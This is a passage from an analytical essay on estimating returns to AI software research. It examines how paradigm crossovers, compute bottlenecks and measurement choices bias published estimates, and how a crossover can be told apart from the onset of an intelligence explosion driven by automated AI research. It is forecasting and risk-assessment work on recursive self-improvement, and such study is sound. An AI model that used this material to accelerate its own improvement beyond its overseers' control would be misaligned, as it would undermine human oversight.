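| Computer vision, 2012–22 | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–19 | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but they rest on little evidence. Each case adds only one growth rate to the prior, and for the two AI domains the median is almost the same as the growth ratio. The data can't show whether the Jones law holds. The prior also favours steady growth, because Erdil and colleagues set its time scale so that input and efficiency would typically both grow exponentially.

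The highest figure, for logic solvers, has the weakest basis. These programs check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Erdil and colleagues derived the solvers' two-year doubling time from the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency and a paper's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

The choice of input measure matters just as much. In computer vision, a growth ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. Part of that growth may reflect that deep learning was a new category. If true research input grew half as fast, the ratio would be 2.9.

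Ho and Whitfill extended the Bayesian estimates to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Epoch AI published in November 2025. They also covered computer vision and reinforcement learning again. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models lies above 1, but all three domains have wide intervals that overlap considerably.

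Later accounts disagree about how Ho and Whitfill measured research input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says they counted unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, because some researchers are more productive than others. They add that earlier work also counted papers, although the 2024 study counted authors. The choice affects r. If each researcher publishes more every year, the number of papers grows faster than the number of authors, and faster input growth means a lower r for the same progress.

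Neither count captures ideas that come from other fields. For example, the residual connections in language models, which let information skip layers of a network, came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including such outside work would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Some fits also give λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of the exponents is still usable even when the individual exponents are not.

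### A calculation from laboratory inputs

Published papers leave out most of the engineering work at AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. They combined researchers and computation for experiments into a single research input, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. These weights are correct if companies divide their budgets efficiently. In that case, if computation takes 60 per cent of spending, for example, a 1 per cent increase in computation raises the combined input by 0.6 per cent.

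| Quantity | Growth rate (natural log, per year) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0-fold |
| Computation | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |

The weight on computation is uncertain. In 2024, OpenAI's budget showed $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computation, a share of 59 per cent for the latter. Counting only research staff, but including shares granted to them and a broader range of research costs, gives about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill use 67 per cent. The growth rate of research input is then 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and

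r = 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96.

Using a spending share of 59 or 75 per cent instead gives an r of 0.99 or 0.93, so the share hardly affects r itself. The growth rate of efficiency matters more, and Ho and Whitfill have to assume it was constant.

### The correction for compute bottlenecks

The threshold of 1 assumed that more AI researchers are all that research needs. If it also needs experiments, and the number of computers is fixed, research input rises less than in proportion to efficiency. Ho and Whitfill model this with a Cobb–Douglas function, in which inputs multiply:

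F = K^ε · L^(1−ε).

Here ε is computation's share, about two thirds. With K fixed and L proportional to A, research input is proportional to A^(1−ε), and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to

A^((1−ε)·λ − β).

It rises with A only if (1−ε)·r is greater than 1. With ε at two thirds, r must be above 3. Equivalently, researchers can divide each estimate of r by three and keep the old threshold of 1. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and the laboratory estimate falls to 0.32. All of these are below 1, so progress driven by software alone would fade.

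For the estimates from papers, this correction assumes that papers are a proxy for research as a whole, including experiments. If they are a proxy only for the people doing research, the growth ratio attributes to researchers some progress that came from additional computation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites the rapid growth of computing as a reason to think that published values of r are too high. It also says they may be too low because most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

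Cobb–Douglas assumes an intermediate degree of substitution between AI researchers and experiments. If researchers can substitute for experiments more easily than that, for example by designing much better ones, they eventually become so numerous that the fixed supply of computers stops mattering, and the threshold for an explosion returns to r = 1. If substitution is harder, the available computation caps the level of research, and no value of r produces an explosion.

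Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether researchers and computation are substitutes or complements. They fitted two versions of a more flexible production function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they ignored the size of experiments, researchers and computation looked like substitutes. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs, the two looked like strong complements. The transformer improvements that showed no benefit in small experiments give the second assumption some support. But the data cover only four companies, and the result depends almost entirely on which assumption is used.

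Forethought's estimates are more favourable to an explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also uses a growth ratio, comparing the pace of software progress with the growth in human researchers. A later study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. These values are already adjusted for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Ho and Whitfill discuss the effect of smarter researchers but don't correct for it, which probably explains part of the gap between their estimates and Forethought's. The value of a smarter researcher relative to an additional one is largely a matter of judgment.

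The Jones law has limits that no correction to r can fix. Jones designed it for an economy in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that if the number of researchers rose without limit, the law would predict unlimited progress almost at once, even though experiments take time and some ideas have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current level of software limits how much additional research can achieve. This avoids the prediction of unlimited progress but is harder to estimate.

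### A threshold based on capabilities

In the simple loop, more efficient software means more AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for better researchers by splitting the loop into steps. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort improves the algorithms. Their condition for acceleration that sustains itself is

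r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, which are staff and experimental computation. All three have roughly tripled every year, so r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. Since both inputs grow at the same rate, their shares of spending don't affect the estimate. They leave out the computation that companies use to run AI systems as researchers, because they lack data on it. That input was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting it would raise input growth and lower r, unless algorithms had also begun to improve faster.

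Across models, capability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each natural-log unit of training computation, or about 7 points each time computation triples. If better algorithms are equivalent to more computation, tripling algorithmic efficiency also adds about 7 points. Progress then accelerates only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

The best available comparison gives a gain of about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding tool in February 2025. Studies had then found no clear gain in productivity from AI. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and (ln 4)/16 is 0.087. To meet the condition, the same 16 points would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues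 think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, although they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

This conclusion depends on r. If each point adds 9 per cent, the condition holds once r exceeds about 1.8, which is within the range that Ho and Whitfill got from papers. The main difficulty is that estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and each would give a different r if inputs tripled every year:

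| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Initial training, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Initial training, their choice | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All software improvements, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All software improvements, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

Their second method estimates the gain in research effort without surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by a factor for how much one capability point is worth compared with more copies of the same model. Older studies put that factor at 0.15 to 0.3. At the higher value, running AI systems would have to take up at least half of all research spending to produce a 15 per cent gain. At the lower value, even the entire budget would fall just short. The studies predate current models,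 so this is only a rough guide.

Another weak point is the claim that better algorithms are equivalent to more computation. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence fails for such improvements. They give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training computation. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that, capability rises only with more computation. Past growth in A would then be a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

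### Which estimates assume a constant pace?

| Estimate | Research input | r, before any bottleneck correction | Assumption about the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Erdil and colleagues) | Researchers | 0.25 | May vary from year to year |
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | Tests | 0.83 | May vary from version to version |
| Four software domains (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 1.1 to 3.5 | Only one average rate in the data |
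| Three AI domains (Ho and Whitfill) | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | Constant |
| OpenAI (Ho and Whitfill) | Staff and computation | 0.96 | Constant |
| AI companies (Cunningham and colleagues) | Staff and computation | 1.0 | Constant or nearly so |

Every estimate for AI, like Forethought's comparison of growth rates, depends on a single average rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate quite weak and note that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues describe past algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, but they don't expect that to last if AI systems begin to speed up research.

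The Stockfish and American estimates allow the pace to change, but they hold θ, β and λ fixed throughout. A new paradigm may make many new easy improvements available, which would amount to a sudden rise in θ. Because θ is constant in the fitted law, the law can account for a kink only as luck or as a response to research input.

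## How does a kink bias the estimate of r?

Almost every published estimate of r for AI comes from dividing an average rate of software progress by an average rate of growth in research. This method works if progress is steady and the constants in the Jones law don't change. A crossover violates both conditions, and it can also change what "efficiency" means. Some of the resulting errors are large enough to move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

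### Where the window starts and ends

In the earlier example of two S-curves, the incumbent has a ceiling of 10 doublings of efficiency, the successor has a ceiling of 20, and the successor takes the lead just before year 10. Suppose research input doubles every year. The growth ratio is then the number of doublings of efficiency per year.

| Window | Frontier's gain (doublings) | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
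| Years 2–6 | 6.1 | 1.52 |
| Years 6–10 | 3.1 | 0.78 |
| Years 10–14 | 8.3 | 2.08 |
| Years 14–18 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Years 2–18 | 19.0 | 1.19 |

An analyst with data for years 6 to 10 would conclude that automated AI research must fade, and one with data for the next four years would conclude that it must explode.

The low figure before the crossover may seem odd, because under the Jones law a slowdown pushes the growth ratio above r. But that result assumes a constant β, and near a ceiling β is not constant. Let M be the highest efficiency the paradigm can reach, and add a factor for the room that remains:

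(1/A)·(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ·(1 − A/M).

The effective β is the percentage by which growth falls when A rises by 1 per cent and research input stays the same. Differentiating gives

β + (A/M)/(1 − A/M).

With λ = β = 1, the returns fall from 1 far below the ceiling to 0.5 at half the ceiling and 0.1 at nine tenths of it. The low figure correctly describes the incumbent at that date, but it is a mistake to apply it to its successor. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level routines that run a model on its chips are already 50 per cent efficient, research can at most double their efficiency.

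They also describe growth spurts, in which progress is fast for a while but doesn't last. Suppose that training needs two processes, each using half the total compute. A tenfold improvement in the efficiency of one raises overall efficiency only 1.8-fold, and even eliminating its compute use would only double overall efficiency. A value of r estimated in the middle of a spurt reflects the process that is improving but not the one that will soon limit progress.

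Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision shows how hard it can be to tell which way the error goes. It covers the period from 2012, the year of AlexNet, to 2022. Efficiency doubled every nine months, or about 13 times, and the growth ratio was 1.45. If roughly four of those doublings (an 18-fold gain) were a one-time benefit of switching to deep learning, the ratio without them would be 1. But the estimate counted only people who published papers tagged as both computer vision and deep learning. Because that category was new, its growth may overstate the growth in research, which would lower the ratio. The two errors would partly cancel, and the data don't show which is larger.

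The two growth rates can also come from different periods. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 figure for algorithmic progress, and they cite its date as one reason for leaving out the later surge in computation for AI coding agents. Their two rates therefore cover roughly the same period, but their r of 1 mostly describes the years before reasoning models.

### Research that has not paid off yet

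Laboratories work on a successor before it takes the lead. The people and computers involved count as research input from the first day, although the frontier doesn't benefit until the crossover. If s is the successor's share of research input, the incumbent receives (1 − s)·I, which grows at the rate

g_I − (ds/dt)/(1 − s).

A constant successor share of total input doesn't affect the growth ratio, because the incumbent's input then grows as fast as the total. The ratio is too low only while the successor's share is rising.

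As a hypothetical example, suppose returns are exactly 1 in both paradigms, so that each one's efficiency rises in proportion to its own research input, and total input doubles every year. In the five years before the crossover, the successor's share of input rises from zero to half. Total input grows 32-fold, but the incumbent's input, and therefore the frontier, grows only 16-fold. Efficiency doubles four times while input doubles five times, which gives a growth ratio of 0.8. In the next five years, the successor's share rises from half to all of the input. The successor's input grows 64-fold while total input again grows 32-fold, so the ratio is 1.2. Over the full ten years, the ratio is 1, the true value.

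In this example, the frontier starts advancing 50 per cent faster at the crossover because researchers moved from one paradigm to the other. Returns did not change, and the ideas in both paradigms were no better than before.

In practice the two errors won't fully cancel. Some of the money goes to successors that never work, and the input measure misses some of the work on successful ones, as with the neural networks that later improved Stockfish. A count of vision researchers before 2012 would have included little hidden effort on deep learning, because so few of them were working on it. The error would be much bigger if a large company spent years on a secret successor.

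### A one-off rise in θ

A new paradigm may offer many easy improvements at once. The simplest way to model this in the Jones law is to raise θ, the constant that sets the overall pace, once and permanently at the crossover. Since r = λ/β doesn't contain θ, the true returns don't change.

Another invented example shows what happens to the estimate. Let λ = β = 1, so that r is 1, and let research input double every year. Efficiency also doubles every year before the crossover. Measure both relative to their values at the crossover, and let θ quadruple at that moment. With β = 1, the law reduces to dA/dt = θI, and its solution is

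A(t) = 1 + 4·(2^t − 1) = 4·2^t − 3.

Efficiency grows 13-fold in two years, 125-fold in five and 4,093-fold in ten. Dividing the number of doublings by the number of years gives growth ratios of 1.85, 1.39 and 1.20, although the true value is 1 in every case.

For longer windows there is a simple approximation. If θ rises by a factor m, and the window covers T years and ends well after the crossover, the growth ratio is about

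r + ln m/(β·g_I·T).

In the example, the excess is about 2/T, so it shrinks slowly as the window gets longer. Starting the window earlier helps only if it makes the window longer. A window that covers the five years before the crossover and the five years after it also gives 1.20.

The formula gives a larger error for a slowly growing field, because the same one-off gain is larger relative to the field's growth. If input in the example grew by 23 per cent a year, as Stockfish's tests did, the ratio over ten years would be 1.62. A small β also increases the error. With λ = β = 0.5 and input doubling yearly, the true r is still 1, but the growth ratios over two, five and ten years are 2.32, 1.72 and 1.39.

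The last of these numbers happens to match one in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. The paper then calculates that, if AI systems did all the research and nothing else held them back, each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If efficiency were doubling every 4.5 months at the start, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

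The match shows that one ordinary kink could produce an excess of the published size, but it doesn't show that the published figure is an artefact. The forecast is also sensitive to much smaller errors. If the true r were 0.2 lower, with β unchanged, the tenfold acceleration would take about 33 months instead of 17, and if r were 1 there would be no acceleration.

Language models show roughly how much a real change of paradigm contributed. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 14.4 doublings. If the transformer supplied a 77-fold gain at the computing budgets of 2017, it accounts for 6.3 of those doublings. Leaving it out reduces any growth ratio based on that record by 43 per cent, so a ratio of 1.9 becomes about 1.1. These figures are uncertain because the two gains come from different methods and the 77 is an extrapolation. Whether the transformer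 should be left out is a separate question.

A rise in θ can greatly affect progress without changing r. If r is 1 and AI systems do all the research, the growth rate is constant and proportional to θ, so quadrupling θ permanently quadruples the rate of progress. When research input grows at a rate set by outside factors, the same rise speeds up progress for only a few years.

### A lasting change in β

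A new paradigm could instead change how quickly ideas get harder to find, and this does change r. In the previous example, let β fall from 1 to 0.8 at the crossover, and let θ stay the same. The true r rises to 1.25. A drop in β has no immediate effect on the pace here, because efficiency is 1 at the crossover and any power of 1 is 1. Progress then speeds up gradually. The solution is

A(t)^0.8 = 1 + 0.8·(2^t − 1).

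In a third case, efficiency itself jumps fourfold and no constant changes. The table gives the growth ratio for each case.

| Change at the crossover | True r afterwards | First 2 years | First 5 years | First 10 years | Years 10–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ rises fourfold | 1 | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| β falls to 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| A jumps fourfold | 1 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

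After ten years, a temporary boost (a rise in θ) and a permanent improvement in returns (a fall in β) give almost the same estimate of r, but only the fall in β would make automated research accelerate. The two can be told apart because the pace of progress is highest at the start and then falls back after a rise in θ, but keeps rising for years after a fall in β.

The jump in A fades fastest because, under the Jones law, higher efficiency makes the next improvement harder to find, however the field achieved it. A fourfold jump therefore leaves progress at a quarter of its earlier pace until growing research input catches up. This slowdown seems right for a lucky find within a paradigm but wrong for a new paradigm, which usually brings new problems that are easy to solve. Progress was not slow in the years after AlexNet, for example.

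### Efficiency across paradigms

All of this assumes that one number can describe efficiency before and after the crossover. But researchers usually measure an efficiency gain by how much more computation the old method would need to match the new one, and that measure can't be used when no amount would be enough.

Suppose the incumbent's score on some test is 60·(1 − 1/C), where C is computation, so the score approaches 60 but never reaches it. The successor has 6 units of computation, and developers gradually improve it.

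| Successor's score with 6 units | Computation the incumbent would need | Measured gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | none |
| 59 | 60 | 10-fold |
| 59.9 | 600 | 100-fold |
| 60 | infinite | infinite |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% counts as a tenfold gain, and cutting it from 1% to 0 counts as an infinite one. A growth ratio that covers this period can therefore take any value, depending on when someone last tested the successor.

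Even when the old method can catch up in principle, the growth ratio depends on which paradigm serves as the reference. Suppose each doubling of computation adds 1 point to the incumbent's score and 5 points to the successor's, and developers then find better algorithms that add 30 points to the successor's score. That gain equals 30 doublings of computation for the incumbent but only 6 for the successor. If research input doubled ten times along the way, the growth ratio is 3 with the incumbent as the reference and 0.6 with the successor.

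An intelligence explosion depends on how well software turns a fixed stock of chips into research, so neither standard is automatically correct. If the question is how many successor-type systems those chips can run, the successor's standard is closer. But if the successor can do research that no number of incumbents could do, counting copies misses the main effect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that nobody knows how A should weigh doing the same task more efficiently against doing new tasks.

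Erdil and colleagues describe two ways researchers have tried to get around the problem. One is to choose a benchmark and a fixed level of performance, then track the computation needed to reach it. This keeps A finite as long as both paradigms can reach that level, but it ignores everything a system can do beyond it. For example, Cunningham and colleagues mention that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, and it can't include what reasoning models added, since predicting text as well as GPT-2 doesn't require it.

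The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems and estimate an average efficiency. This uses more of the data, but the average depends on assumptions about how the paradigms compare. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach fully satisfactory.

### Gains that came with more computation

A subtler error arises when the successor can match the incumbent at any scale but its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's does over the LSTM. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that such gains make published values of r too high. Efficiency and computing power rose together in the past, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have happened only because training runs got bigger. That part would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

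A short derivation gives the size of the error. Suppose that measured efficiency is the product of what researchers contributed and a part that grows with training computation C:

A_measured = A·C^κ.

Taking growth rates and dividing by the growth of research input gives

growth ratio = r + κ·(g_C/g_I),

provided that A itself is on its steady path. For the transformer compared with the LSTM, the power laws that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply κ ≈ 0.28. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If research input triples each year, these figures add about 0.36 to the growth ratio with no contribution from research after the transformer's invention.

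That number applies only when the LSTM is the reference, and recent estimates mostly compare transformers with other transformers, so their error could be smaller. But longer records suggest that it can also be larger. Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025 imply that efficiency would have doubled about half as many times if computation had stayed fixed, which would roughly halve any r based on that record.

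The past may be a poor guide even after this correction, because the amount of computation researchers expect to have influences what they look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because it expected to have more computation each year. Similarly, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would probably look for improvements that suit it, and might find more of them than Forethought's figures suggest. The paper on automating AI R&D also lists a shift towards methods that rely less on computation as a reason r could be higher.

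When a calculation uses past progress but assumes that future hardware is fixed, the direction of the error is fairly clear, but its size is not. If computation keeps growing at the old pace, most of the correction is unnecessary, though progress would then no longer come from software alone.

Scale also affects research input. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's models, a laboratory with four times the computation and training runs four times as large can do only as many useful experiments as before. Counting raw computation would then overstate the growth of research input and make the estimate of r too low. Correcting the estimate wouldn't make an explosion more likely, because under the same assumption the fixed number of chips would limit research whatever the value of r.

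### Returns within a paradigm and along the envelope

Whether a kink biases the estimate of r depends on what r is used for. An estimate of how much progress more researchers would get out of today's methods should leave out gains from a change of paradigm, but someone who thinks automated researchers would also find the next paradigm and the one after it should include them.

The two kinds of return can fall on opposite sides of 1. Suppose that a successor arrives every time efficiency has risen by a factor Y, and that each one multiplies θ by m. Averaged over many paradigms, θ then rises in proportion to A^(ln m/ln Y), and the returns along the envelope are

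r_envelope = λ / (β − ln m/ln Y).

If λ = 0.8 and β = 1, returns within each paradigm are 0.8. If θ also doubles after every four doublings of efficiency, returns along the envelope are 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07. When AI systems do all the research, the rate of progress falls by 43 per cent during each paradigm and doubles at the next crossover, so each paradigm starts 15 per cent faster than the last. An observer with data from only one paradigm would see an intelligence explosion fizzling out, while data spanning several paradigms would show a gradual acceleration.

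The formula works only if research brings about the successor paradigms. In the earlier example with λ = β = 1, if θ quadruples every ten years, the growth ratio settles at 1.2 over many decades. If more research by automated researchers would bring each new paradigm sooner, 1.2 is the right estimate of r for an explosion. If the successors came from better chips or from discoveries in other fields, more AI research on the same chips wouldn't bring them sooner, and the right estimate is 1. The historical record could be identical in both cases.

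*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* counts new paradigms among the software advances that could drive an explosion, which supports using the envelope to estimate r. Cunningham and colleagues give reasons to expect narrower progress, at least at first. AI systems should help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. They might keep improving benchmark scores without making the major breakthroughs, although Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow system could stumble on one. A successor would also be out of reach if it overtook the incumbent only at a scale larger than the available chips allow.

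The difference between r within a paradigm and r along the envelope may not matter for a while. In the calculation that ends with progress ten times as fast, efficiency doubles about 8.5 times along the way, which would take a little over three years at the present pace. Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models arrived five and seven years apart, so this much progress could fit within the current paradigm if enough of it is left. Whether an explosion starts would then depend on the within-paradigm r, while the returns along the envelope would determine whether it continues past the current paradigm's ceiling.

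### What would correct the estimates?

The most direct correction is a break term, which lets θ take a new value at the crossover. In the regression form of the Jones law this becomes

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ + δ·D − β·ln A + λ·ln I + error,

where D is 0 before the crossover and 1 after it, and e^δ is the factor by which θ rises. Erdil and colleagues work out that the original law needs growth rates for at least three periods, and a fourth to estimate the size of the noise. A break of unknown size and date needs two more. Six is the bare minimum and wouldn't give a precise answer, but each of their estimates for AI rests on a single average.

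With enough data, a kink can even help to separate β from λ, which is nearly impossible while efficiency and research input grow steadily together. A crossover disturbs the steady growth, and the pace takes longer to return to its earlier level when λ is smaller. In the fourfold example, the pace falls from 4 times its earlier level to 1.6 times after one year and 1.2 times after two. Estimating λ this way requires several measurements a year of both efficiency and research input, starting before the crossover. The method also fails if researchers rush into the field at the same time, as they did after AlexNet, unless the input measure records their arrival accurately.

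Jump processes, which allow for rare lucky leaps as in the Stockfish study, need even more data. They treat a crossover as a leap in A that makes the next gains harder to find (the third row of the table above). An analyst can check this against the pace of progress just after the jump. If the pace drops, a jump process fits well. If it rises, θ or β has probably changed, and a model that doesn't allow for that change will bias the estimate of r.

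A window that covers whole cycles, such as from one crossover to a later one, needs far fewer measurements. It averages over the incumbent's flattening, the successor's rise, and shifts of research between them. But it can estimate only the returns along the envelope, and it requires a measure of efficiency that remains meaningful across every crossover in the window. There are also few cycles to use, with only two from AlexNet to reasoning models. If paradigms arrive at irregular intervals, an extra one in the window can change the estimate substantially. In the example where θ quadruples every ten years, a fifteen-year window may contain one rise or two, giving a growth ratio of about 1.13 or 1.27.

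Separate series for each paradigm would show the returns within each one and, with enough paradigms, what a crossover adds. Constructing them would require data that companies rarely publish on the successor's performance while it was still behind and the research devoted to each paradigm. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for some of the necessary data, including experimental computation by area over time, the training computation of models since 2024, and efficiency measured at several scales, which would also show how much of the progress depends on growing computation. Dividing the research between paradigms would still involve guesswork, because better training data or faster chip routines can help both.

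## How can a crossover kink be told from the start of an intelligence explosion?

When the frontier begins to rise faster, a better paradigm may have overtaken the old one, or AI systems may have started to speed up the research that improves them. Both appear as an upward bend on a chart of benchmark scores. After a crossover, the pace jumps once, may rise slightly further if the successor is still below the midpoint of its S-curve, and then falls. If AI is instead speeding up its own research and r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before.

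### Doubling times compared

The feedback case uses the earlier figures from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The table compares this case with a constant pace and with a hypothetical crossover that cuts the doubling time from 4.5 months to 3 and leaves it there.

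| Doublings | Latest doubling with feedback (months) | Total with feedback | Total after a crossover | Total at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 18 | 27 |

Compared with a constant pace, feedback saves three months over three doublings and about twelve over six. But the crossover stays ahead of feedback for the first four doublings because its whole gain comes on the first day. A large, sudden speed-up is therefore, if anything, a reason to suspect a crossover. The length of the latest doubling distinguishes the two better than the total time does. The sixth doubling takes 1.1 months with feedback, but still takes 3 months after the crossover.

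Weaker feedback is harder to detect because progress speeds up more slowly. If r were 1.2 instead of 1.39, with β unchanged, six doublings would take nearly 20 months instead of 15. The three estimates of r behind the published average have 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which no explosion would occur.

The signature could also fail in a real explosion. If each doubling took 76 per cent as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 19 months, so the pattern has to break at some point. Training time may be what breaks it, since a large training run can take three months or more and the fourth doubling in the table takes only two. Developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much progress that allows. If training time did limit progress, the pace would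 rise for a while and then level off, much as it does after a crossover.

### Why the first year doesn't settle it

Outsiders can see benchmark scores but not software efficiency. One doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on the ECI, by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. The next table uses this conversion to compare the same three cases, assuming smooth progress between doublings and the same growth in computation in all three.

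| Months since the speed-up | Feedback minus constant pace (ECI points) | Feedback minus crossover (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 | −2.8 |
| 12 | 4.8 | −1.2 |
| 15 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

For the first fourteen months, the explosion and crossover curves are never more than 3 points apart, while the published interval for GPT-5's score alone is 9 points wide. Scores from several models give a more precise estimate of the trend than one score does, but the estimate would have to be much more precise to separate these two curves.

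Someone who mistakes a crossover for an explosion raises a false alarm and may call for emergency measures against an acceleration that was about to stop by itself. The opposite mistake delays the warning. By month 14, the next doubling takes about five weeks, and progress reaches ten times its original pace about three months later.

Waiting for more evidence reduces the risk of a false alarm but increases the risk of responding too late. To see the doubling time shorten twice in a row, an observer needs three complete doublings, or 10.5 months, and measurements precise enough to distinguish a doubling time of 4.5 months from one of 3.4. A rule triggered by the first bend would be much quicker, but the 2024 break in benchmark trends would also have triggered it. Since then, the ECI has risen along a straight line, which fits a crossover better than an explosion. Epoch AI also compared separate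 straight lines with other curves, including a hyperbola, the shape that feedback with r above 1 would produce. The straight lines did better on most measures.

### AI can speed up research without an explosion

Under the Jones law, the pace of progress at any given level of efficiency is proportional to θ·I^λ. If AI assistants double research input once, the pace rises by a factor of 2^λ, just as it would if a crossover had raised θ by that factor. In both cases the gain fades as ideas get harder to find, so no measurement of the pace alone, however accurate, can tell the two causes apart.

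AI could also keep speeding up research for years even with r below 1. As AI automates more research tasks, research input grows unusually fast and progress accelerates. Progress slows again once little is left to automate. Whether AI is causing the speed-up is therefore a separate question from whether the loop would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training computation.

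The next table lists observations that should help tell the two apart. Its predictions are inferences from the simple models, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Observation | Crossover alone | AI help, r below 1 | AI feedback, r above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after the speed-up | Holds, then falls | Rises during automation, then falls | Keeps rising |
| Productivity of research | Unchanged | Higher | Higher and still rising |
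| The incumbent's own curve | Unchanged | Steeper | Steeper |
| When the successor flattens | Speed-up ends | Some of it carries over to the next paradigm | It carries over and grows |

Anyone comparing productivity should first check whether research input grew faster. A sudden increase in a company's chips or staff could explain faster progress without a new paradigm or AI researchers. But extra input doesn't rule out a crossover, because a crossover can attract more input, as AlexNet's victory did.

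Productivity is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures that are difficult to reconcile: the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's engineers estimated, an 8-fold rise in the code each engineer there merges per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Lines of code are a poor measure when code has become easy to write, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

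Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also uses the price of computation as an indirect sign. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips doesn't, each chip does more valuable work and should cost more to rent. Todd thought in spring 2026 that prices might be rising for this reason. But growing demand from customers would also raise prices, as would a crossover to a paradigm that makes better use of chips.

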